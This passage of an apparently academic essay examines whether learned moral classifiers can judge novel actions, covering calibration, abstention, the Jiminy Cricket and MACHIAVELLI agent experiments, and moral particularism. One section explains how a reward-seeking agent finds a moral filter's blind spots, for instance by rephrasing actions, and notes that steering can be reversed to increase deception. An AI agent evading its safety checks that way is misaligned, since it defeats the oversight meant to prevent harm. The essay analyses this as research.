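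Past mistakes are also a poor guide to how bad the next one will be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. They deny that the AI's better record settles whom to believe when the two disagree, because a count of errors leaves out what the errors are like. People's mistakes tend to be near misses, whereas an image classifier may take a cube for a hippopotamus. Rathkopf and Heinrichs are less sure that an error can be so radical when a system chooses between only two answers. It surely can be in moral judgement, where a classifier with only two verdicts could still call committing genocide to create jobs "not wrong". A developer who had estimated *C*_miss from misjudged quarrels between flatmates would underestimate the harm of that error by many orders of magnitude.

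### Calibration on new kinds of case

Researchers usually measure how far a model is from being calibrated by sorting its outputs into bands, taking the gap between the average probability and the actual frequency in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bands that contain more outputs. Suppose people condemn 60 of the 100 actions that a classifier scores at 0.7 and 30 of the 300 that it scores at 0.1. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is (100 × 0.1 + 300 × 0)/400 = 0.025.

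If the error is large, developers can correct the scores with a second, much simpler function fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides every raw score by the same number. Dividing by 2 changes a raw score of 3 to 1.5 and lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.82.

A classifier is calibrated only relative to a particular set of cases. Suppose it gives 0.7 to taking things without asking, and people do condemn about 70% of such acts among flatmates. In a hospital, nurses routinely fetch equipment from the next ward without asking, and hardly anyone minds. The classifier still gives 0.7, but the true figure may be 5%. In that case, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.7 will wrongly block nurses from doing their jobs.

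A calibrated model can carry over to a new setting under certain conditions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' work, lists two for the case where only the mix of inputs changes. The same input must get the same verdicts in both settings, and the old data must include some of every kind of input found in the new. If a tenth of the training cases came from hospitals, a developer could recalibrate the model for use in hospitals by giving those cases more weight. A new moral consideration breaks the second condition because the old data has no cases of it to give more weight.

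Changes much smaller than an unfamiliar action can worsen calibration. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input in capital letters, without changing the wording, cut a text model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted to ordinary text reduced that error to 0.169, and one fitted to capitals reduced it to 0.116. For image models, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that one measure of calibration error was about eight times as high for handwritten digits from a new source as for digits from the training sources.

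*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how a fixed threshold can fail on unfamiliar data. Its classifier judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, accuracy was 13.8% with the old threshold and 86.8% with a threshold chosen on the new data. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold gave nearly every case one answer and the new threshold gave nearly every case the other. So choosing a new threshold may have mostly meant finding out which answer was more common. It also required labels from the new benchmark, and a developer facing a morally new kind of action has no labels until someone judges a few examples.

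None of these experiments used a moral classifier, and some other results are more encouraging. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* summarises earlier work which found that larger models with more pretraining tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, and the improvement carried over to general-knowledge questions, though not completely. Still, the models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions.

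### Confidence far from the training data

Research on inputs unlike anything in training has produced mixed results. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, in a common type of network, the probability of some answer approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a network built from ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces, like a sheet of paper with many folds. A straight line away from the centre eventually crosses the last fold, and from there the raw score changes at a constant rate. For example, if the score is 0.5*d* − 1 at distance *d*, the probability is 0.38 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at 10 and 0.9999 at 20.

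No fixed threshold can guard against overconfidence about an unfamiliar action. If the classifier confidently answers "not wrong", *p* approaches 0, and the action passes whether the threshold is 0.2 or 0.002. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because a raw score that grows without limit still grows without limit when divided by a temperature of 2.

However, the proof needs inputs of unlimited size. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. It doesn't directly apply to sentences either, because they draw on a limited vocabulary and language models rescale their internal numbers at every layer. As a remedy for overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to be unsure about random noise, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)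 adds an extra class to the network that becomes the most likely prediction far from the training data. But the textual equivalent of noise would be gibberish, and a classifier that had learned to be unsure about gibberish might still be just as confident about boiling crabs.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found much milder behaviour in practice. They tested networks on eight datasets, including one of text. As the inputs differed more from the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, roughly what a network would output if it had to ignore the input. In a moral classifier, that constant would be the share of training labels that are "wrong". Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs fitting the learned weights poorly, which makes the signal inside the network shrink from layer to layer until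 terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

Suppose that 30% of the training examples are labelled "wrong". Very strange actions then get a *p* of about 0.3, whatever they are. A threshold of 0.2 blocks them all, and a threshold of 0.5 allows them all. This is predictable, so a cautious developer could set the threshold low enough to block unfamiliar actions. But the default verdict then depends on the share of wrong acts in the dataset, which usually reflects how somebody collected the data.

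The two findings are compatible, since the proof concerns inputs of ever greater size and the experiments used blurred pictures, sketches and product reviews. Kang and colleagues also say that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur. A more basic difficulty with moral novelty is that an action can raise a new consideration even when its description resembles the network's training data. "Posting my own DNA results on a genealogy website" consists of ordinary words and resembles many harmless acts of sharing one's own information, so there is no particular reason to expect the signal to shrink. The network will most likely output a low *p*, for the same reasons it would for posting one's own holiday photographs.

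### Letting the classifier abstain

Defenders can reply that a classifier needn't judge every action. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the standard approach, selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high and the case goes to a human expert, a stronger model or further data collection.

The same argument applies when the system can also ask a human. Suppose the loss is 2 for blocking an action needlessly, 8 for allowing a wrong one and 1 for asking. If *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when 8*p* > 1, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 2(1 − *p*) > 1. The system should therefore allow actions with *p* below 0.125, block those with *p* above 0.5 and ask about everything in between.

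Abstaining below a probability threshold works well if the probabilities are good. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) cites a proof that abstaining based on confidence alone is generally not the best policy unless the classifier is already the best possible one, and it favours training the decision to abstain as well. Abstention can also be unfair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with few examples in the data, and that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between them and everyone else.

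To make abstention the default on unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network whose predicted rewards drift towards the averages will abstain. These networks abstained more as the inputs became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers never did.

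A probability threshold is less dependable for a moral classifier that has only two verdicts. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4. If half the training labels are "not wrong", always answering "not wrong" scores an average of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the network should still abstain. But if 90% are "not wrong", the same answer averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which beats abstaining. A network trained mostly on innocent acts would therefore tend to approve unfamiliar ones.

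Abstention can help with morally new actions only if the classifier is more uncertain about them. Most of the evidence concerns contested cases rather than new ones. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), language models could pass a decision to a human, and did so in 68–100% of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a well-known collection about whom a self-driving car should spare. That is encouraging, but these dilemmas are famous and recognisable from their form. Llama 3.3 passed 97.7% of them to a human with an extra hint and 99.9% without it, which looks more like a reaction to the type of dilemma than an assessment of each case.

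Other studies found that language models hesitate too little. The models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) expressed indecision about which patient should receive a transplant far less often than people did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured the share of judgements that were close to even. It was 0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, even though these models agreed comparatively well with people's choices.

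A model's uncertainty partly predicts how stable its verdict is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for a verdict on the same scenario several times, then changed the scenario slightly. Verdicts that varied between runs were more likely to flip after the change, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. But even when a model gave nearly the same verdict every time, the estimated chance of a flip was 15–25%. A system that consulted a human only when verdicts varied between runs would miss these cases.

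A contested case has many conflicting verdicts, while a new case has no relevant ones. An output of 0.5 could reflect either, and a classifier could output 0.05 even if its training labels never reflected the consideration that matters. Removing a consideration from the labels, as in the proposed test with the boiling crabs, would show whether the classifier's uncertainty rises, but none of these studies did that.

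### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was the most direct early test of a moral threshold in a system that takes actions. It used 25 text adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s, in which a player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. Over six months, a team of students went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every morally significant event with a severity from 1 to 3. Trespassing is a 1, theft a 2 and killing a person a 3. The students marked an act as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if other reasons might outweigh it.

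In the games' expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent trained only to score points will therefore learn to act immorally in some cases, and the researchers wanted to see whether a moral classifier could restrain it.

Their agent, CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to propose commands. A second network estimated the value *Q*(*c*, *a*) of each command *a* in context *c*, meaning the reward that the agent could expect from then on. The classifier was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, and it changed the values as follows:

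*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − *γ* × 1[*f*(*a*) > *τ*].

Here *f*(*a*) is the classifier's immorality score and *τ* is the threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the penalty, which the researchers set at 10. If attacking a guard has a value of 4 and an immorality score of 0.8, and opening a door has a value of 1 and a score of 0.05, a threshold between the two scores lowers the attack's value to −6 and leaves the door's at 1. CALM chose commands with probabilities proportional to e^*Q*, so the penalty nearly banned a command by making it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others.

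The context *c* appears in *Q* but not in *f*. The classifier received only the word "I", the command and a full stop, as in "I take the lamp." Whether that is theft depends on who owns the lamp, which the input did not specify. In the terms of the earlier ladder example, the agent's own terse command was the description of the act.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.39 so that the classifier would raise false alarms on 10% of the harmless commands in a sample from the games, based on the games' own moral annotations. They didn't derive it from the cost rule, under which 0.39 would mean that a missed wrong is about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. On the same sample, the classifier ranked a random immoral command above a random harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

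| Agent | Immorality per episode | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALM without a classifier | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| With thresholded penalty | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| With penalty proportional to the score | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| With thresholded penalty and a perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The classifier reduced immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, a fall of 39%, with almost no loss of progress in the games. (The paper's text gives 64%, which is about how much higher immorality was without the classifier than with it.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a perfect judge, the games' own annotations, immorality fell to 0.13. The classifier therefore achieved only about two fifths of the reduction that the perfect judge did. The penalty itself works very well, and most of the remaining immorality came from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier had scored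 63.4% on the hard commonsense items in ETHICS, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected better moral models to close the gap with the perfect judge.

The proportional penalty, in which the agent subtracts *γ* × *f*(*a*) from every value, did worse on both counts than the thresholded one. If *f* were an accurate probability, the proportional penalty would resemble subtracting the expected cost of doing wrong, as the cost argument recommends. But two harmless commands with scores of 0.05 and 0.25 get penalties of 0.5 and 2.5, and this meaningless difference can outweigh a real difference in reward. The threshold removed such noise by ignoring all scores below 0.39. Its better results suggest that the scores were too unreliable to use as probabilities on these commands.

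The researchers also tried a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, and blocked commands that scored too low. Overall immorality was higher than with the commonsense classifier, at 2.44, but immorality of the gravest kind, such as killing a person, was about a quarter lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.054. These numbers are small, but they fit the point that an action more likely to be wrong is not necessarily more seriously wrong.

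### Classifiers in games they have not seen

More recent work gives the classifier the context it lacked in Jiminy Cricket. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of several kinds of conduct, such as killing, stealing and deception. Each classifier receives the scene as well as the proposed action, and the researchers tested it on games left out of its training.

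Average accuracy on the unseen games was 88.8%, though it was only 67% for unfairness. The classifiers detected an average of 89.6% of the target conduct, but average F1, which also counts false alarms, was only 24.4%. The stealing classifier detected 97.6% of thefts, but its F1 of 11.7% implies that only about 6% of the actions it flagged were thefts. Most actions involve no stealing, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than correct detections.

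Part of the trouble comes from how the researchers balanced the training data. For killing and some other conduct, they had nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones, but trained on equal numbers of each. The resulting classifier gives probabilities as if half of all actions were killings. To correct its output, one multiplies the odds by the true ratio of positives to negatives, about 1 to 200. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 9 × 1/200 = 0.045, which is a probability of about 4%. Comparing the raw 0.9 with a cost-based threshold of 0.2 would block an action that the rule allows. Elkan shows how to use the same relationship deliberately, by changing the share of negative examples until a fixed threshold matches the costs.

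Mujtaba and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the threshold. They first trained an agent to maximise game points and then, without retraining it, mixed its preferences with the classifier's:

*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) × *P*_agent(*a*) + *α* × *P*_classifier(*a*).

Each *P* is a set of probabilities over the options in the current scene, and *α* sets how much weight the classifier gets. If the agent would attack with probability 0.9 and retreat with 0.1, and the classifier's preferences are 0.05 and 0.95, then *α* = 0.5 gives 0.475 for attacking and 0.525 for retreating. The classifier's preferences depend only on differences between the options' raw scores. Balanced training raises all of these scores by roughly the same amount, so the distortion cancels out. Choosing between options takes a correct ranking, which is a weaker requirement than calibrated probabilities.

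The table shows results for ten test games, with violations scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 100. Each steered agent tried to avoid one kind of conduct. For the two kinds of steered agent, the total is an average over these agents, and each of the last two columns shows results from the agents steered away from the conduct it measures.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
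|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with a thresholded penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered afterwards, *α* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered afterwards, *α* = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Steered by a perfect judge | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

The classifiers clearly recognised killing and deception in stories that they had never seen. But when steered at *α* = 1, the agent scored no more points than a random one, because it no longer tried to score any. The older method, which applies a thresholded penalty during training as in Jiminy Cricket, kept most of the points and removed most of the extra violations. Steering is better at suppressing one chosen kind of conduct and needs no retraining, so somebody can change the target at will, including for the worse. Reversing the direction raised deception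 by the agent trained with the penalty from 98 to 162.

Avoiding one wrong can also lead to another. Killing was negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. The unseen games have new plots and characters, but the annotators looked for the same kinds of violation in all of them. The results therefore support generalisation to new combinations of familiar moral considerations, but don't test generalisation to new considerations.

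### Why a search for reward finds the errors

A held-out test measures how often a classifier errs on a preselected sample of actions. An agent pursuing reward chooses its own actions, so it can often do wrong even when the classifier's error rate on the test is low.

Suppose that 1,000 actions are available and 100 of them are wrong. The classifier misses 10% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones, so it permits 10 wrong actions and 810 harmless ones. An agent that picked at random from these would do wrong about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose that the 20 most rewarding actions are all wrong, and that the agent takes the most rewarding action that the same classifier permits. It will do wrong if the classifier misses any of the 20. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would still leave an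 18% chance.

Real games are less extreme than this, but 17.2% of rewarded actions in Jiminy Cricket were immoral, which is enough for the effect to matter. Learning strengthens the effect, even if the agent has no intention of deceiving the classifier. The agent gets nothing for a flagged action and moves on, but if it tries an immoral action that the classifier misses, it collects the reward and tries the action again.

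An agent that can phrase the same action in several ways has more chances to get past the classifier, which has to catch every version. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, a bachelor's thesis that built on Jiminy Cricket, tested another moral model and found that adding a full stop could completely change its verdict. The same model never marked killing a troll as immoral, however Lubbers phrased it. An agent using that model as its conscience could kill a troll under any of those phrasings without being flagged. A classifier would likewise miss a whole class of actions whose morality depends on a consideration missing from its labels.

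The finding that outputs drift towards a cautious average is also less reassuring when an agent searches for actions. Kang and colleagues found that outputs did not drift this way on adversarial inputs, which are altered step by step until the network gets them wrong. An agent that keeps whichever actions avoid a penalty carries out a crude version of the same procedure.

The experiments so far don't show how large the effect is. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 in Jiminy Cricket mixes errors the agent sought out with errors it would have met by chance. To separate them, researchers would have to compare the classifier's miss rate on actions a trained agent prefers with its rate on a random sample of actions. Immorality stayed below the unrestrained agent's level throughout training, so the search did not cancel the classifier's benefit. But the agents completed less than 4% of a game, so they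 were not searching very effectively.

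## Is there a learnable pattern in right and wrong?

Better data and thresholds help a classifier only if moral verdicts follow a pattern it can learn. A network trained on a million coin tosses will still predict only about half of the next ones correctly. Defenders of learned moral evaluation assume that verdicts have a learnable pattern, as grammar does. Moral philosophers were debating that assumption well before anyone trained a network on verdicts.

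### Reasons that change sides

Most people would say that morality contains principles, such as "keep your promises". *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways of reading them. Read as an absolute principle, it means that breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever can be said in its favour. Read as a contributory principle, it means that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other features can count for more. Someone who misses a promised lunch to help a car crash victim violates the absolute principle but can still accept the contributory one.

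Dancy thinks that good moral judgement depends on neither kind. His view, moral particularism, rests on the claim that a feature which counts for one act may count against another, or not count at all. He calls this the holism of reasons and argues that it holds outside morality too. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Wiping a tired man's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it, but not if he is tired from torturing somebody. Similarly, a person who promises not to keep their next three promises may have no reason to keep that promise.

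If Dancy is right, a learner can't note which way a feature counted in the labelled cases and rely on its counting the same way in the next one. That sounds fatal for moral classifiers, but Delphi's verdicts on ignoring a phone call already contain a feature that changes sides. Let *x* be 1 during working hours and 0 otherwise, let *y* be 1 for the boss's call and 0 for a friend's, and let *w* be 1 if ignoring the call is wrong or rude. Then

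*w* = 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*

gives all four verdicts. Moving the call into working hours changes *w* by −1 + 2*y*, which is −1 for a friend and +1 for the boss. The feature's direction depends entirely on context, and yet a formula with four terms covers every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists, who defend principles, make the same point using Kant. For Kant, that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness is morally acceptable, and this is both holistic and perfectly principled. So holism implies that features interact, but not that they interact irregularly.

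Generalists can therefore write the exceptions into the principle: keep a promise unless it was a promise to do something immoral, was made under duress, and so on. Dancy replies that the absence of duress is not a reason to keep a promise, but only enables the promise to be a reason. This distinction matters for explaining why an act is right, but much less for classifying it, because a classifier's output depends on the whole description, including both reasons and enabling conditions.

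A classifier would struggle if moral principles had endless exceptions. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, too many to label, and if the verdict on each combination had nothing to do with the others, labeling some would not help a classifier judge the rest. Particularism threatens learned moral evaluation only if morality is something like this, and the examples of torturers and phone calls fall far short of showing that it is.

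### Does "wrong" have a shape?

According to Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, the philosopher John McDowell claimed that the actions a moral word correctly applies to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Wrong acts include poisonings, forged signatures and jokes at a funeral, and on this view no description in terms of bodies, pain, property or beliefs fits all wrong acts and nothing else. McDowell concluded that an outsider who could not imagine caring about what a community cares about might memorise all its past uses of a moral word and still not know how to apply it to the next case.

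A moral classifier's success on unseen actions does not refute McDowell's argument. The classifier resembles his outsider, but it did not learn from non-moral descriptions alone. Its pretraining text is full of people calling things cruel, petty or decent, and it could have picked up from them which acts strike people as alike. A fair test would need pretraining text with every trace of moral attitude removed, which would probably leave little of a novel or a newspaper. Because classifiers may learn from people's moral judgments, shapelessness could be true without harming their performance much.

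The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, the meaning of "wrong" doesn't include any non-moral pattern, but someone who knew which acts were wrong might still discover one. In the strong form, there is no such pattern to discover. Only the strong form would limit a learner confined to non-moral facts, and we can't settle whether it is true just by analyzing concepts. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen doubts that moral words are special in this respect. He argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why non-moral classifications seem unable to capture moral ones. If he is right, learning to apply "wrong" needn't differ in kind from learning to apply many other words.

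Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. It guarantees that some function maps non-moral facts to moral verdicts. But that function might be just an endless table with one row for each possible act, so neither side counts it as a moral principle. Nobody could learn such a table from a sample of its rows.

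### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, that there must be more to right and wrong than such a table. They start from the fact that non-moral information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, then hear that breaking it saved a life and think it right, then hear that many more people died as a result and think it wrong again. Tsu reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

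1. People have finite minds and learn moral words from a finite number of cases.
2. They can nevertheless apply these words correctly to cases they have never met.
3. If the acts that a word applies to had nothing non-moral in common, nothing would explain this ability.
4. So the acts do have something in common, and competent speakers have latched onto it, even if they can't put it into words.

The common element may be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that games share no single feature. Chess resembles tennis in one respect, and tennis resembles catch in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that these overlapping similarities still form a pattern, since every game has at least one feature from a certain list. A list of features ("takes what belongs to someone else, or causes needless pain, or betrays a trust") applies to acts that have not happened yet. This distinguishes it from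 a list of past wrongs, whose members have something in common only in the sense that the members of any collection do, because each is either the first item or the second or the third.

Tsu is not persuaded, partly because of an objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield. Garfield argues that a pattern people can learn would have to be fairly short and clear, given the limits of our minds, yet nobody has written one down. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people learn patterns they can't articulate, but Tsu objects that they must then explain how. That was a reasonable demand in 2012, but neural networks have since learned from examples to write grammatical English and recognise faces. The patterns they use are spread over millions of weights, and nobody can state them. These networks may not learn as people do, but they show that a pattern can be learnable without being short or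 clear.

The argument is weaker about how far the pattern extends. It infers a pattern from people's success with new cases, so its conclusion covers only the kinds of case in which people succeed. It doesn't show that the pattern extends to cases that divide competent speakers, such as that of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court over removing her feeding tube.

### Dancy's appeal to neural networks

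Dancy addressed the challenge in his 1999 essay "Can a particularist learn the difference between right and wrong?" He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn the difference without moral principles. A network follows rules, such as the formula for adjusting its weights, but none of these rules is about promises or pain. Whatever the network learns about promises or pain comes from examples.

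Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what such a learner would know. Someone who understands the word "and" can handle "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "And what do you think you are doing?", though the three uses share no single core meaning. Similarly, an experienced moral judge knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, which helps with cases unlike the earlier ones. The judge can infer that a feature that mattered in one case may well matter in another, but not that it must. Principles can still be useful as reminders of the kind of importance a feature can have. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, finds this concession in Dancy's earlier work.

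Other philosophers were drawing similar lessons from neural networks. Paul Churchland had argued since the late 1980s that a trained network places similar cases close together in an abstract space, and that children learn morality by acquiring prototypes in such a space instead of learning rules. Andy Clark agreed that no short list of rules can capture moral knowledge, but he thought that stated rules and arguments still matter because people use them to direct one another's attention and work out moral problems together.

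Dancy's suggestion may not help him against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, so it computes a fixed function from descriptions to verdicts. If it does well on new cases, that function must capture something that old and new cases share, which is all Jackson, Pettit and Smith meant by a pattern. The network contains no principle that a person could read and use, so Dancy can be right about that too. The prospects of a moral classifier depend more on the pattern than on whether anyone can turn it into a principle.

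A network that only stored its training cases would help neither side. Dancy needs one that generalises. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built some small networks to see what they would do.

### Jack, Jill and the violinist

In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), Guarini gives two reasons for modelling ethics on a computer. His own was to understand human moral reasoning. His Moral Case Classifier covers only two people, Jack and Jill, two things that either can do to the other (kill or allow to die), six motives and eight consequences. Each has its own code, a short list of numbers.

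The network takes in a case one phrase at a time: "Jill", "kills", "Jack", and then a motive or a consequence. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that do the intermediate calculations, and 1 output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the hidden units' values into 24 more units, which feed them back in with the next phrase and so serve as short-term memory. During training, the target output was 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini found that the network learned much faster when he trained it to classify a case as it unfolded. When he gave it a verdict only at the end of each case, it sometimes failed to learn at all.

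In the version Guarini described in 2013, he trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The most interesting cases derive from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a sick violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may disconnect yourself, which amounts to letting him die to escape a burden somebody forced on you. Guarini labelled cases of this type permissible and killing for the same purpose impermissible.

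| Case | In training | In the test | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing someone to die, which frees the agent from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | permissible every time |
| Killing someone, which frees the agent from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | impermissible every time |

These are in effect contrast pairs, and the network got all 66 right after only eight examples. Freedom from a burden appears in both rows, so the network had not simply learned that this feature is good or bad. The test cases were new to it, so it could not have memorized their answers, though its roughly 800 adjustable weights were more than enough to memorize the 59 training cases.

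#### What the network had learned

Guarini tested whether the killing and the freedom contributed separately to the network's judgment of "killing to be free of a burden", or whether the network treated the case as an indivisible whole, as Dancy's more radical allies might say. He first gave it a bare "Jack kills Jill", which he had never trained it on directly, and it classified the case as impermissible. Then he replaced the verb with a code absent from its training, giving "Jill (blank) Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and it classified that case as permissible. The killing seemed to move the network toward "impermissible" and the freedom toward "permissible".

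Guarini also examined the network's 24 hidden units, whose values place every case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, as Churchland had described. He measured how far a case lay from the permissible and impermissible clusters using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each cluster's spread. Suppose a case lies 3 units from the centre of a tight cluster, whose members are typically 1 unit from the centre, and 4 units from the centre of a looser one, whose members are typically 2 units out. The case is nearer the tight cluster by ordinary distance, but nearer the loose one by Mahalanobis distance, because 4/2 is less than 3/1.

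By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against the act and freedom counts in favour of it at both stages, but freedom weighs more in the hidden units and killing weighs more at the output. This explains how someone can condemn an act and still see that it resembles acts they accept. The resemblance would be hard to explain if the combination of killing and freedom were an indivisible whole.

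Guarini concludes that the network is best understood as having learned weak contributory standards, which fix whether a feature counts for or against an action but let how much it counts vary from case to case. Nobody programmed in these standards, which exist only implicitly in the network's weights. His *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) had already raised doubts about whether networks support Dancy's version of particularism.

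He adds a general argument against extreme holism, the view that a feature has no tendency to count for or against an act outside the case in which it occurs. A learner who believed this could not apply anything from old cases to new ones, and we would all be "massive lookup tables". Dancy avoids the problem by allowing that features count for or against an act by default, though context can reverse this. Guarini suspects that context reverses it less often than particularists think. He imagines a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, with others trapped behind him. To get out, they might have to kill him, wound him badly, or merely ask him to push harder. Even people who would permit the killing should see that it resembles the wounding far more than the asking. This is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act when outweighed, but hard if saving lives has cancelled its badness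 altogether.

All this is good evidence about what a network can learn, but weaker evidence about morality. In these cases, killing always got one label and allowing to die always got the other, so a network that fitted the labels was likely to end up with tidy standards. If the labels had been full of exceptions, the same network might have matched Dancy's view far more closely.

Every test case was also a recombination of a few phrases that Guarini had chosen because they mattered. Representing a new consideration would require a new code, and the experiment with the blank verb suggests what would happen then. The blank verb's code was new to the network, so the familiar part of the case determined the output. That output was "permissible", and it would have been the same if Guarini had intended the code to mean "tortures".

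### Do children learn from examples too?

Children, like classifiers, start with examples, and most grow up able to judge situations their parents never mentioned. Defenders cite this against sceptics who say that examples can't teach anyone to judge new cases. If people learn this way, they argue, the method can't be hopeless.

Some psychologists and philosophers would deny that people do it this way. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech, with too little correction, to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with much of it. John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer, among others, made the same argument about morality. Small children already distinguish harm done on purpose from harm done by accident, and older children and adults distinguish killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect. Hardly any parents explain this second distinction, and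 most could not state it. If children's experience is too limited to teach them such distinctions, something inborn must supply them. That would weaken the defenders' reply, because a network does not inherit what humans are born with.

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues answer that children can learn more from the evidence than it seems, if they are good statisticians. Suppose a child is choosing between a narrow rule that forbids hurting people and a broad rule that also forbids letting them get hurt, and that the broad rule covers twice as many situations. If the child's corrections are a random sample of what the true rule forbids, then about half of them should be about hurting under the broad rule, and all of them under the narrow rule. The probability that ten corrections are all about hurting is therefore (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, under the broad rule, and 1 under the narrow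 rule. After ten such corrections, the child can reasonably conclude, without being told, that doing harm is different from allowing it.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random. Parents may comment on hitting because it is loud and visible, in which case their silence about neglect means little. The calculation also assumes that the child can already think of both rules, so it explains how a learner chooses between distinctions but not where the distinctions come from.

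The same logic gives bad results for new moral considerations. Someone who has heard thousands of acts condemned, none of them for hurting an animal, should grow steadily more confident that animals don't count. A classifier or a child using good statistical reasoning on those verdicts would come to approve of boiling crabs alive.

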